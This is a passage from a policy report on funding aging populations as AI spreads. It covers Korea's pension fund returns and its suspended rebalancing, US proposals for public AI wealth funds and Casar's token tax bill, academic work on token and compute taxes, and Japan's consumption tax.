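Together these leave the fund about 41 trillion won ahead of the assumption, which is worth roughly one year. The first row is probably too generous, because each further year of pensions costs more than the last. The earlier projections may also have started from older, smaller reserves, in which case part of the four or five years came from gains before 2025.

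The fund lost 8.22% in 2022, its worst result. If it lost the same percentage of its reserves at the end of 2025, it would lose 120 trillion won. Adding the 66 trillion won it should have earned instead brings the shortfall to 186 trillion won, or four to five years of pensions. That would cancel the whole improvement from 2025.

At a cabinet meeting in May 2026, First Vice Health Minister Hyun Soo-yeob estimated that investment gains had delayed depletion by about seven years, from 2071, assuming a steady 5.5% return. President Lee Jae Myung asked why some 300 trillion won had added only seven years, and said he had heard 20 to 30, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *NPS reports record gains amid stock market rally*. Kim Yong-ha, a former president of the Korean Pension Association, has suggested that an average return of 5.5% could delay depletion by 24 years, to 2095. The official calculations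 give a much shorter delay because pension payments will eventually far exceed contributions. Invested at 4.5%, the 176 trillion won from 2025 would grow to nearly 1,000 trillion by 2064, but would then cover the shortfall for only about five years.

The fund's growth depends on how much returns vary as well as on their average. Kim Hee-sun (2026) reports in *'반도체 불장'에, 고갈시기 4~7년 늦췄지만* that Kim Woo-rim, an analyst at the Budget Office, distinguishes a steady 4.6% return from an average of 4.6% that includes losses. If a year like 2025 were followed by one like 2022, the average return would be 5.3%, but the fund would grow by only 4.4% a year. Losses do more damage once the NPS has to sell assets to pay pensions, because it would be selling after prices had dropped.

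### How the rally ended the reform talks

The 2025 reform changed the rates but not the system's structure, and lawmakers had expected to continue reforming it. The pressure to do so disappeared once share prices rose. The advisory panel to parliament's special committee on pension reform finished its work in May 2026. On June 8 the president told reporters that further reform was necessary but would carry "a huge political cost," so it was fortunate that Korea would not have to discuss it for quite some time.

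Park Myung-ho and Yun Suk-myung, who had co-chaired the committee, said that unrealized gains were creating "a false sense of security." Public pension spending is still on course to exceed 15% of GDP in about 60 years. Delay also makes reform harder, because each year more voters are retired and fewer have a long career of higher contributions ahead of them. By the time the NPS published its third-quarter losses in late November, politicians were arguing about who had caused them.

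### The shares the fund did not sell

The NPS sets a target for how much of its money goes into each type of asset. If a rally pushes Korean shares too far above their target, the fund's rules require it to sell some of them and buy other assets. This rebalancing keeps the fund from depending too heavily on one market.

On January 26, 2026, the fund management committee, which the health minister chairs, raised the target for Korean shares from 14.4% to 14.9% of the fund and suspended rebalancing until the end of June. On May 28, six days before local elections, it raised the target to 20.8% and widened the margin by which holdings could exceed it.

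| | Total reserves, trillion won | Korean shares, trillion won | Korean shares, % of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,458 | 264 | 18.1 |
| March 2026 | 1,526 | 321 | 21.1 |
| June 2026 | 1,866 | 543 | 29 |
| July 2026 | 1,684 | 419 | 24.9 |
| September 2026 | 1,664 | about 435 | about 26 |

Before the May decision, the upper limit for Korean shares was 19.9%. Returning to that limit at the end of June would have required selling about 172 trillion won of shares. Analysts had worried about much smaller sales, of up to 74 trillion won, once the suspension ended, as Jun reported in *Market braces for pension fund's stock rebalancing* (2026).

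NPS chairman Kim Sung-joo told lawmakers in October that the original rules would have required the fund to sell more than 800 billion won of shares a day, over 10% of trading on the KOSPI. He also said that analysts' forecasts for Korean shares had been positive at the time (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *National Pension Service sees losses mount as Korean stocks plunge*). The opposition People Power Party accuses the government of using pension savings to prop up the market before the elections, and wants a special counsel to investigate.

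The parliamentary audit gave each side some support. iNews24's *與野, 국민연금 국감서 '리밸런싱 유예' 공방* (2026) reports that the pension funds for private school teachers and the postal service did not suspend rebalancing, and that the government employees' fund exceeded its limit but corrected this within 20 trading days. Those funds are much smaller, so their sales would have moved the market less. The ruling Democratic Party answered that the NPS had bought no additional Korean shares after the suspension. That is a weak defense, because keeping shares that the rules required it to sell also supports the price. Still, no published evidence shows that the government gave an order. The committee's minutes would help, but the law keeps them secret for a year, or four years if the committee votes for it.

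The cost of the suspension depends on when the fund would otherwise have sold. If Korean shares had been at the old 19.9% limit on June 30, the fund would have lost about 34 trillion won less in the third quarter, a sixth of the total fall, ignoring the effect of its own sales on prices. If it had sold everything above the limit in January, it would have missed most of the rally. By December 2 its Korean shares were probably worth about 340 trillion won, down from 395 trillion in February but well above their value at the end of 2025. The clearer loss is that the fund had little cash to buy shares when they became cheap, and it was even a net seller when the KOSPI was 20% to 30% below its peak.

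Newspim's *증시 급락에 흔들린 국민연금 수익률* (2026) reports that Health Minister Jeong Eun-kyeong asked people to judge the fund on long-term results across all its assets. The fund still returned 13.28% in the first nine months of 2026, its best result for that period in at least eight years, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s NPS Assets Fall 11% to 1,664 Trillion Won* (2026).

### Proposals for public ownership in the United States

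Korean workers and their employers paid for the NPS's shares through decades of contributions. The United States has no comparable fund because Social Security holds only government bonds, so proposals there must include another way to acquire shares.

In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would own stakes in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. AI companies and the government would both contribute, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, but the proposal does not specify how much. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

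By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Under the terms being discussed, OpenAI would donate the shares, The Free Press Journal reports. Its existing owners would then hold a smaller part of the company, and taxpayers would pay nothing up front. For every $1 trillion that OpenAI is worth, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each person only about $7. The Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* includes the question of whether such stakes are meant to build a fund for households, like Norway's, or to serve national security.

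Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is far larger. It would charge AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue a one-time tax, payable only in newly issued shares. The government would then own half of each company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, cutting the existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%. Those owners, who include pension funds and people saving for retirement as well as billionaires, would therefore pay for the whole fund. The bill also covers data centers, AI chips and advanced robots.

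Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices and could pay each American more than $1,000 a year by paying out 5% of its value. That is about $350 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP, and would cover roughly 70% of Social Security's long-term gap if Congress gave it all to the program. But the bill directs the money to cash payments, health care, education and housing, and reserves none of it for pensions.

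The payments would also be hard to sustain. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders says the money would come from dividends, but many AI companies make no profit. If dividends came to 1% of the shares' value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. Sanders's office says companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the yearly payout would fall too. Alaska's oil fund, the bill's example, paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and retirees could not rely on a pension that varied that much.

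Political control is part of the design. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of a company's financial interests. Those priorities may have merits as AI regulation, but they conflict with paying pensions, which requires the highest safe return. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warns that government involvement in company boards would slow innovation. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

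### Korean chips or foreign shares

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix accounted for more than 70% of the nearly 200 trillion won that the NPS's Korean shares lost between the end of June and mid-October, according to *국민연금 석달 반 만에 182조 증발… 국민 노후자산 흔들리나* (Kim Bo-ra, 2026). Korea's tax windfall comes from the same companies. If the chip boom ended, the government would have less revenue to support the pension fund just as the fund lost value.

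The value of Korean chip shares, like the tax windfall, depends on data center construction abroad, so the shares are an incomplete hedge against AI taking over jobs in Korea. If Korean companies replace staff with foreign AI services, part of the lost wages becomes profit for the sellers. A pension fund that owns shares in those sellers receives some of that profit, as Japan's reserve can through its foreign holdings.

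Foreign shares also carry risks. When the won strengthened in the third quarter, the NPS's overseas assets lost value in won. Moving tens of trillions of won abroad would also put pressure on the currency. Nam In-soon, a Democratic lawmaker, used this argument to defend the suspension of rebalancing. An AI crash would hit American technology companies as well as Korean chipmakers, so diversifying also means owning bonds and companies that have little to do with AI. If the NPS had spread its money this way, it would have missed part of its record gains.

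The case for investing more abroad gets stronger as Korea ages. The Budget Office expects the fund to start shrinking in 2049 and warns that selling so many assets could considerably affect Korean markets. The buyers of Korean shares would be a smaller generation of savers, many of them already paying 13% of their wages into the pension system. Foreign shares would go to buyers all over the world, and selling them would also give the government less reason to protect the KOSPI.

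## The token tax bill in the US Congress: taxing AI use directly

Korea's public revenue from AI comes from companies that make hardware. A bill in the US House of Representatives would instead tax companies that sell AI and spend the money on jobs, including jobs in elder care. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on August 6, 2026. Its starting rates of 2% and 3% would raise very little compared with the cost of pensions.

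The House referred the bill, H.R. 10044, to its committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). It has not come to a vote. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and Casar would have to introduce it again.

### What the bill would tax

AI companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. The bill would tax companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, describes two calculations:

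token amount = 2% × market value of the tokens processed

transaction amount = 3% × (revenue from AI services + certain deals with related companies)

The company pays either the token amount or the revenue amount, whichever is larger. At the starting rates, a company with $100 million in AI sales and tokens worth the same would owe $2 million on the tokens or $3 million on the revenue, so it pays $3 million. The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company gives away a lot of AI for free. Casar told The New York Times that taxing the higher amount stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. The bill also counts deals with related companies, which makes it harder to hide revenue by selling cheaply to a subsidiary.

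The starting rates apply while the US unemployment measure U-4 is at or below 5%, and both rise when it goes higher. U-4 counts unemployed people plus those who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. It rises in any recession, so the tax could go up even when AI did not cause the job losses. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

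Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because there may be no sale to tax. A company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses.

Casar (2026) first proposed a somewhat different tax in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*. He suggested measuring both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, and charging more for AI used by big corporations than by individuals. He argued that a tax on use would raise money even if employers fired people before AI companies made a profit, when a corporate tax would raise nothing.

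### Where the money would go

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modeled on the agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits in 17 areas, such as housing, child care and elder care. PRIA's summary mentions no fixed share for any area. The grants would have to create jobs of at least 30 hours a week with health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. People would have to do the main duties themselves. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training.

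Full-time hours and benefits would make care jobs easier to fill but also more expensive. If a job cost $60,000 a year with benefits, $1 billion would pay for about 17,000 workers across all 17 areas.

The bill gives Social Security no direct funding, so the program would gain only from the payroll tax on the new workers' wages. On a $45,000 wage, that tax is $5,580 a year.

The unemployment trigger also fits a jobs program better than a pension system. In an aging country, AI may mostly do work that companies cannot find people for. Unemployment would then stay low, keeping the tax rate low while pension costs kept rising. Japan, with unemployment of about 2.5%, would have stayed at the starting rates. Rep. Greg Casar's office quotes the computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, as saying that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions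 of jobs.

### Counting tokens and falling prices

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, gives the most detailed plan for collecting a token tax. It proposes a percentage charge on the price of tokens, which the AI provider would pay to the government. At a 10% rate, the provider would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens.

Tokens are an inconsistent unit because companies split text into them in different ways, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Many models also produce reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A tax on the number of tokens would therefore charge different amounts for the same work. Taxing their value, as the bill does, avoids most of this problem as long as the tokens are actually sold at a real price.

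Taxing value has a different weakness, because token prices can fall quickly. If the price drops by 90%, usage must grow tenfold to keep tax revenue the same. A fixed charge per token would not shrink, but it would become a much heavier tax as prices fell. For example, a charge of $1 per million tokens would rise from 10% of the price to 100% if the price fell from $10 to $1.

Irwin and colleagues think a token tax tracks the value of displaced work better than a tax on FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and an engineer then halves the FLOPs it needs for the same job. They say the FLOP tax would halve while the token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage charge, which would also halve if the provider passed the savings on to customers.

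Cheap AI is a problem for any tax meant to replace payroll taxes. Suppose a company replaces an employee who earns $50,000 with AI services that cost $5,000 a year. If the employee finds no other job, Social Security loses $6,200 a year. A 3% tax on the AI services raises $150, about a fortieth of the loss, and replacing all of it would take a 124% tax. Korea's 2018 cut in its tax credit for automation, the so-called robot tax, made up for about a twentieth.

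### Companies that run their own models, and providers abroad

A company can avoid buying tokens by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues consider this a core problem for the tax because no outside provider records the use. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips and into chips that can prove what they have been running. Either would require a government to know a lot about companies' computers.

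The bill's rule for open-weight models depends instead on why a company uses one. If an insurer dismisses 200 claims handlers the month it installs a model, the reason is fairly clear. If 200 people retire over five years and the insurer does not replace them, it may say it could not find staff. Irwin and colleagues rate taxes triggered by layoffs as hard to audit, and in an aging workforce many jobs would disappear through retirement. The rule could also push large companies to run their own models, leaving small ones to pay the tax in the price of the services they buy.

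A stronger argument for a token tax, at least outside the United States, is that a government can tax a foreign AI company's sales to local customers even when it cannot tax the company's profits. The company could not avoid the tax by moving its data center to a low-tax country, because the tax depends on where the customer is. Japan pays foreigners more than ¥10 trillion a year for digital services of all kinds. Even if all of that were for AI, a 10% charge would raise about ¥1 trillion, less than 2% of what Japan spends on public pensions.

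The United States might also retaliate. It threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure than one country. They point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

### How an audit would work

An AI company has an incentive to charge customers for all their tokens and report fewer to the tax office. It could also run a cheaper model than the one it sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company whose computers run the model to check the reports, in up to three steps:

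1. The cloud company estimates token use from its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use for that kind of model and language. Norway has used official prices in a similar way to tax oil companies.
3. If that also fails, the AI company has to show an independent auditor how its model generated the tokens.

Only the last step would work today, because the methods for the other two do not exist yet. It is also the step AI companies would resist most, since it exposes trade secrets. A cloud company may not be an independent check, because some, like Google, run their own models on their own cloud. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such a company, but it would then be auditing itself.

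For ordinary sales, tax officials could compare a provider's reports with customers' invoices, as they do for other sales taxes. Token audits matter more for free services and for AI that a company uses itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that a FLOP tax would probably be easier to audit, and they are open to combining it with a token tax.

### Why taxing final use distorts less

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favor AI taxes that fall on what people consume over those that fall on what companies use to produce. They draw on the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government that can tax what people earn and buy should not also tax the inputs companies use, because doing so leads companies to produce wastefully.

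Suppose a retailer can handle customer questions with an AI service for $100 or with a redesigned website for $108. Without a tax, it buys the AI service. A 10% tax on AI raises the price of that service to $110, so the retailer redesigns its website instead. The economy spends $8 more on the same result, and the government collects nothing. A tax on what the retailer sells to its customers would raise money without affecting the choice between AI and the website.

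A tax on inputs can also build up as products pass from one business to the next. If a software company pays it on AI and then sells a product to an accounting firm, the tax becomes part of the product's price, which the firm passes on to its own clients. In a companion article, *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore support token taxes on consumer chatbots but not on AI used in manufacturing or research. They compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

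By this standard, Casar's bill is poorly designed because it taxes sales to businesses. In the New York Times interview, Casar answered that AI use would grow along with job losses, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. That is a good argument for linking the revenue to job losses, but taxing sales to businesses would still be wasteful.

One drawback of exempting businesses is that a company could replace its accountants with AI and pay no token tax. Irwin and colleagues also want to exempt business use, although one of their reasons for the tax is to stop the tax system from favoring AI over workers. An exemption makes most sense in countries with a value-added tax, which can apply to the final sale of whatever the AI helped to produce, but the United States has no federal value-added tax.

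### How the advice changes as AI replaces more labor

Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages. In stage 1, AI takes over much of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments then have to rely less on taxing wages. In their model, the most a government can raise from wages is

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, 26% when it receives 70%, and just under 10% when it receives 90%. These are limits that no government would want to reach, but they show how quickly the base shrinks. Wages might still rise in absolute terms if AI made the economy much larger.

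Their main replacement is a tax on consumption, which people pay whether their money comes from wages, profits or savings. The rate would have to be roughly 37.5% to raise as much as all current US taxes, about a quarter of GDP. Token taxes on consumers could be a small part of such a system. Taxes on robots and computing power would be a fallback if governments could not raise enough from consumption.

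In stage 2, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, so people consume little of it. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly, including through compute and robot taxes. In the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If AI capital grew from 100 to 120 in a year, the government would take 4.8 and leave 115.2 to keep growing.

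In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) thinks governments may not need to wait for stage 2 to tax capital. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits, and he argues that these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth some lost investment. He also doubts that taxation would mean much if AI systems were no longer under human control.

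### The case for and against taxing machines

The Diamond–Mirrlees result assumes that a government has good enough taxes on everything else. Economists who support some tax on machines usually argue that governments lack such taxes.

One argument for the tax is that the current system already distorts the choice between people and machines. Suppose a worker costs $100 in wages plus $7.65 in the employer's payroll taxes, and an AI service that does the same work costs $105. The company chooses the AI even though it costs more than the wage. A 3% tax raises the price of the AI to $108.15, which makes the worker cheaper. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, conclude that the United States taxes labor too heavily compared with equipment and software, which leads to too much automation. They prefer correcting the tax rates on labor and capital, with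 a tax on automation as a second choice.

Cutting payroll taxes would be the cleanest fix because it would make workers cheaper, but it is expensive in an aging country. Payroll taxes pay for pensions, so the government would have to find the same money elsewhere. A token tax leaves payroll taxes alone, but it helps only when the worker and the AI cost about the same. If the AI costs $20, a 3% tax adds 60 cents, so the AI is still cheaper than any worker who costs more than $20.60. The tax also applies when AI helps workers instead of replacing them, such as when a care home uses an AI assistant to write up its records.

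*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that a robot tax is worthwhile as long as routine workers who are too far into their careers to retrain are still working. Once they retire, the best robot tax is zero. A tax justified this way would be temporary, so it could not provide lasting funding for pensions.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) calculates the best tax on robots, given that governments cannot fully compensate the workers who lose from new technology. Using estimates of how robots affect wages at different income levels, it puts that tax between 1% and 3.7%. The rates in Casar's bill fall in that range, but the estimates describe factory robots, and AI may affect different workers. The paper also shows that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, whereas the bill raises its rate as more people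 lose their jobs.

Taxing technology that displaces workers could also encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive, according to work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that Korinek and Lockwood discuss. This effect would fade once labor had lost most of its economic value.

On the other side, Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the features of AI that worry people make it a bad thing to tax. Investors can build data centers anywhere, so if one country taxes them, they build elsewhere until the return is as high as before. Workers in the taxing country then have less capital to work with and earn less. That would shrink the wages that pay for pensions. This problem is smaller for a tax based on where customers are, but businesses that paid more for AI could still invest less or move.

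### What a token tax could raise

If a country spends 2% of its GDP on taxed AI services, a 10% levy raises at most 0.2% of GDP. The net gain would be smaller, because customers would buy less AI at a higher price and companies can usually deduct such taxes from their taxable profits.

The OECD expects public pension spending in its member countries to rise by 1.2% of GDP by 2050, and the levy would cover a sixth of that increase. Korea's pension spending is due to rise by 4.6% of GDP, and the levy would cover about a twenty-third of it. If the revenue went to long-term care instead, it would cover roughly a seventh of the OECD's projected increase in care spending.

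Actual AI sales are probably well below 2% of GDP. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized sales of about $30 billion, or 0.1% of US GDP, and their sales have grown since. The table shows what the tax would raise at several levels of sales, assuming a US GDP of $32 trillion. The last column compares revenue from the 10% levy with Social Security's long-term funding gap, which averages 1.5% of GDP, or about $480 billion a year.

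| Taxed AI sales per year | Share of GDP, % | Raised at 3% | Raised at 10% | 10% levy as a share of the Social Security gap, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.1 | $0.9 billion | $3 billion | 0.6 |
| $300 billion | 0.9 | $9 billion | $30 billion | 6 |
| $640 billion | 2 | $19 billion | $64 billion | 13 |
| $4.8 trillion | 15 | $144 billion | $480 billion | 100 |

The bill's 3% tax would raise $9 billion on $300 billion of sales. If a fifth of that went to training and the rest were split equally among the 17 areas, elder care would get about $420 million. At $60,000 a job, that would pay for about 7,000 care workers in a country with more than 60 million people over 65.

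Even if AI did much more of the work, AI sales could remain too small if its price were low. Americans now earn about $16 trillion a year in pay and benefits. Suppose AI did a quarter of their work at a tenth of the cost. AI companies would receive $400 billion a year, and a 10% levy would raise $40 billion. Social Security would lose about $350 billion, a quarter of its payroll tax revenue, if the displaced workers found no other jobs. Most of the $3.6 trillion that companies saved would become higher profits or lower prices, which a token tax does not cover.

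### Supporters and critics

Several people who build or fund AI support taxing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he called this a "reasonable solution to the problem," although it was against his economic interest. Bill Gates wants taxes on tokens and robots because the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, which also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, suggested exploring taxes on automated labor to help pay for safety-net programs.

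The economist Simon Johnson, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, supports a tax on computing power, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, describes the price of a token as the wage of a machine. Companies can deduct both wages and token costs from their taxable profits, but they pay payroll tax, which funds Social Security, only on wages.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, argues that automation lowers prices, so people buy and invest more and companies need more workers. It recommends better training and unemployment insurance. Japan's experience with factory robots gives some support to the argument about jobs, but in Korea slower wage growth probably cost the pension system more than the extra jobs brought in.

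Casar expects the tax to make some companies adopt AI more slowly, and he sees that as an advantage because workers would have more time to adjust. This argument is weaker where workers are scarce. If a care home or factory cannot fill its vacancies, slower automation reduces output without protecting anyone's job. Casar also rejects the objection that the tax would help China, calling it an invitation to a race to the bottom. He does not say how American companies would avoid losing customers to untaxed rivals.

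According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns that restrictions on data centers would send them, and their tax payments, abroad. He would start by ending their subsidies. Senator Ron Wyden's plan would end several tax breaks for data centers and add a tax on their operators' revenue. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, less than 0.01% of GDP.

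The most important criticism for pensions is that an AI tax may raise too little revenue. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel object that lawmakers are choosing among taxes before deciding what a tax should achieve. Leddy reports that they expect an AI tax to slow adoption without necessarily raising enough to help with the national debt. They would instead reform taxes on capital, which is already taxed less than labor and will probably receive much of the gain from AI. ITEP (2026), a left-leaning tax institute, does not endorse any single AI tax and would strengthen taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations.

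Supporters of the token tax can reply that Congress has struggled for decades to tax capital gains more heavily, while a tax on AI sales is new and simple to explain. It would also create a system that Congress could expand later. But so far, only Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, have proposed taxing AI companies. Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC said he was "not hearing anything" about AI taxes from Republicans, according to Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. He thought they would be even more careful after President Trump defended data centers in a social media post on August 31.

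## Japan's consumption tax: paying for old age from spending instead of wages

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to rely more on consumption taxes as AI takes over work. Japan has been moving that way for other reasons. Between 2014 and 2019 it doubled its consumption tax from 5% to 10%. The tax applies to most of what households buy, and by law the government spends the added revenue on social security. In autumn 2026 the government asked parliament to remove most of the tax on food.

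### Two increases and a promise about the money

Japan introduced its consumption tax in 1989 at 3% and raised it to 5% in 1997. Businesses charge the tax on their sales and reclaim what they paid on their own purchases, so the final buyer bears the cost. In 2012 the governing Democratic Party of Japan and its two main rivals agreed on a law to raise the rate in two steps. It rose to 8% in April 2014 and to 10% in October 2019, though food stayed at 8%.

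The law reserves the revenue for pensions, health care, long-term care and support for children, except for one percentage point that goes to local governments for general use. The first increase gave the government permanent funding for its half of the basic pension. The second helped pay for free preschool, higher pay for experienced care workers and a supplement of about ¥5,000 a month for low-income pensioners.

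In fiscal 2024 the consumption tax brought in about ¥32 trillion, of which roughly ¥29 trillion went to social security. Contributions from workers, employers and retirees came to about ¥80 trillion. Benefits cost about ¥138 trillion, so contributions covered 58% of them and the consumption tax 21%. Other taxes and borrowing covered most of the rest.

Reserving consumption tax revenue for social security is a weaker constraint than it sounds. Social security already takes far more tax money than the consumption tax raises, so an extra yen from the tax can replace a yen that the government would have borrowed. Most of the money from the 2012 plan was meant to replace borrowing in this way.

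### Why spending holds up better than wages

In the earlier example, automation raised output from 100 to 120 while wages stayed at 60, so pension contributions did not grow. If workers spend everything they earn and owners of capital spend half, spending rises from 80 to 90, and a 10% consumption tax collects 9 instead of 8. The government collects part of the extra profit without a new tax on companies or investors.

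Revenue still grows more slowly than output, by an eighth compared with a fifth. In the European simulation, consumption tax revenue grows as fast as output, but its households spend everything they receive. If the owners in the example saved all of the extra 20, the tax would still collect 8. Saving postpones the tax until the owners or their heirs spend the money, but the government has to pay pensions this year. Japanese companies outside finance have also kept more than ¥600 trillion of past profits, which households can't spend until the companies pay them out.

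If the extra 20 went to foreign owners, Japan might never collect consumption tax on it. The same is true of the profits of the foreign companies behind Japan's digital deficit.

### A retired household and a working household

The table compares two households. The retired couple receives the ministry's model pension of ¥226,000 a month and spends all of it. The working household has one earner, who takes home the male average of about ¥369,000 a month, and it saves ¥80,000 of that. The spending patterns and the gross pay of ¥455,000 are assumptions.

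| Yen per month | Retired couple | Working household |
|---|---|---|
| Income after deductions | 226,000 | 369,000 |
| Food, before tax | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Other taxed purchases, before tax | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| Untaxed spending, such as rent and health care | 40,200 | 37,400 |
| Savings | 0 | 80,000 |
| Consumption tax | 15,800 | 21,600 |
| Tax as a share of income, % | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Pension contributions, including the employer's half | 0 | 83,000 |

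The retired couple pays less tax in yen than the working household but a larger share of its income, because it saves nothing. A household that received ¥1.5 million a month in dividends and spent ¥600,000 of it might pay about ¥48,000 in tax, or 3.2% of its income. The differences are smaller over a lifetime, since the working household will pay the tax on its savings when it spends them in retirement.

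Raising both consumption tax rates by one point would cost the retired couple ¥1,700 a month and the working household ¥2,300. Collecting the same ¥4,000 through pension contributions would take another 0.9% of pay from the worker and the employer, and the retired couple would pay nothing. With the consumption tax, retirees pay more than two-fifths of the increase and so help fund their own pensions.

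Indexing pensions to prices can undo this. The extra point raises the retired couple's cost of living by about 0.75%. If pensions rose in full with prices, the couple would get the ¥1,700 back, and the pension system would pay out what the tax had collected from them. Japan's rules prevented most of that after the first increase. Consumer prices rose 2.7% in 2014, mainly because of the tax, but pensions rose only 0.9% in April 2015. The government applied the macroeconomic slide for the first time that year and withdrew the last of an earlier overpayment.

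### How aging changes what each tax collects

Aging weakens the consumption tax too, though less than it weakens taxes on wages. Sicsic and Hourani, in *The impact of population ageing on tax revenues in OECD countries* (June 2026), isolate the effect of a country's age structure on its tax revenues. They take the amount of tax people pay at each age and vary the number of people at each age using past data and population projections from 1950 to 2060. They assume that tax per person within each age group rises in proportion to GDP per person.

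Suppose a person of working age pays tax equal to 50% of GDP per person, someone over 65 pays 25% and a young person 5%. If those groups make up 57%, 20% and 23% of the population, tax revenue is 34.7% of GDP. If the shares change to 50%, 30% and 20%, revenue falls to 33.5%, although nobody's tax rate has changed.

That drop of just over a point, calculated from invented numbers, is close to the paper's average. According to Regfollower, a tax news service, tax revenue in OECD countries would be on average 1 percentage point of GDP lower with the age structure of 2060 than with that of 2022. More than ten countries would lose over 2 points, and ten others would gain. Each country's result depends mainly on how far the working-age share of its population falls and how much of the tax people over 65 pay. A country that taxes spending as well as wages collects more from older people, so it should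 lose less.

An earlier analysis, OECD Ecoscope's *Population ageing and government revenue* (2023), reached the opposite result. It projects that revenue will rise slightly relative to GDP, because governments tax pensions and what retirees buy with them, but not by enough to cover the extra spending on aging. It assumes that wages keep their share of GDP, so a smaller workforce earns more per worker. In the 2026 simulation, tax per worker only keeps pace with GDP per person, so total tax from workers shrinks relative to GDP as their numbers fall. That is roughly what would happen if machines did the missing workers' jobs and the income went to owners who paid no extra tax on it. The newer result is therefore more relevant to AI labor, even though the simulation leaves out changes in productivity and wages.

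The main taxes respond to aging in different ways:

| Tax on | Effect of aging | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Falls most | Fewer people work |
| Pensions | Grows, at lower rates | Pensions are smaller than the wages they replace |
| Consumption | Falls somewhat | Spending peaks in middle age |
| Company profits and property | Changes less | Depends less on people's age |
| Savings and inheritances | Can grow | Older people own much of the wealth |

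In earlier research summarized by Regfollower, aging cuts revenue from income tax, payroll taxes and social contributions by 9% per person. The loss is smaller if a shortage of workers pushes up wages.

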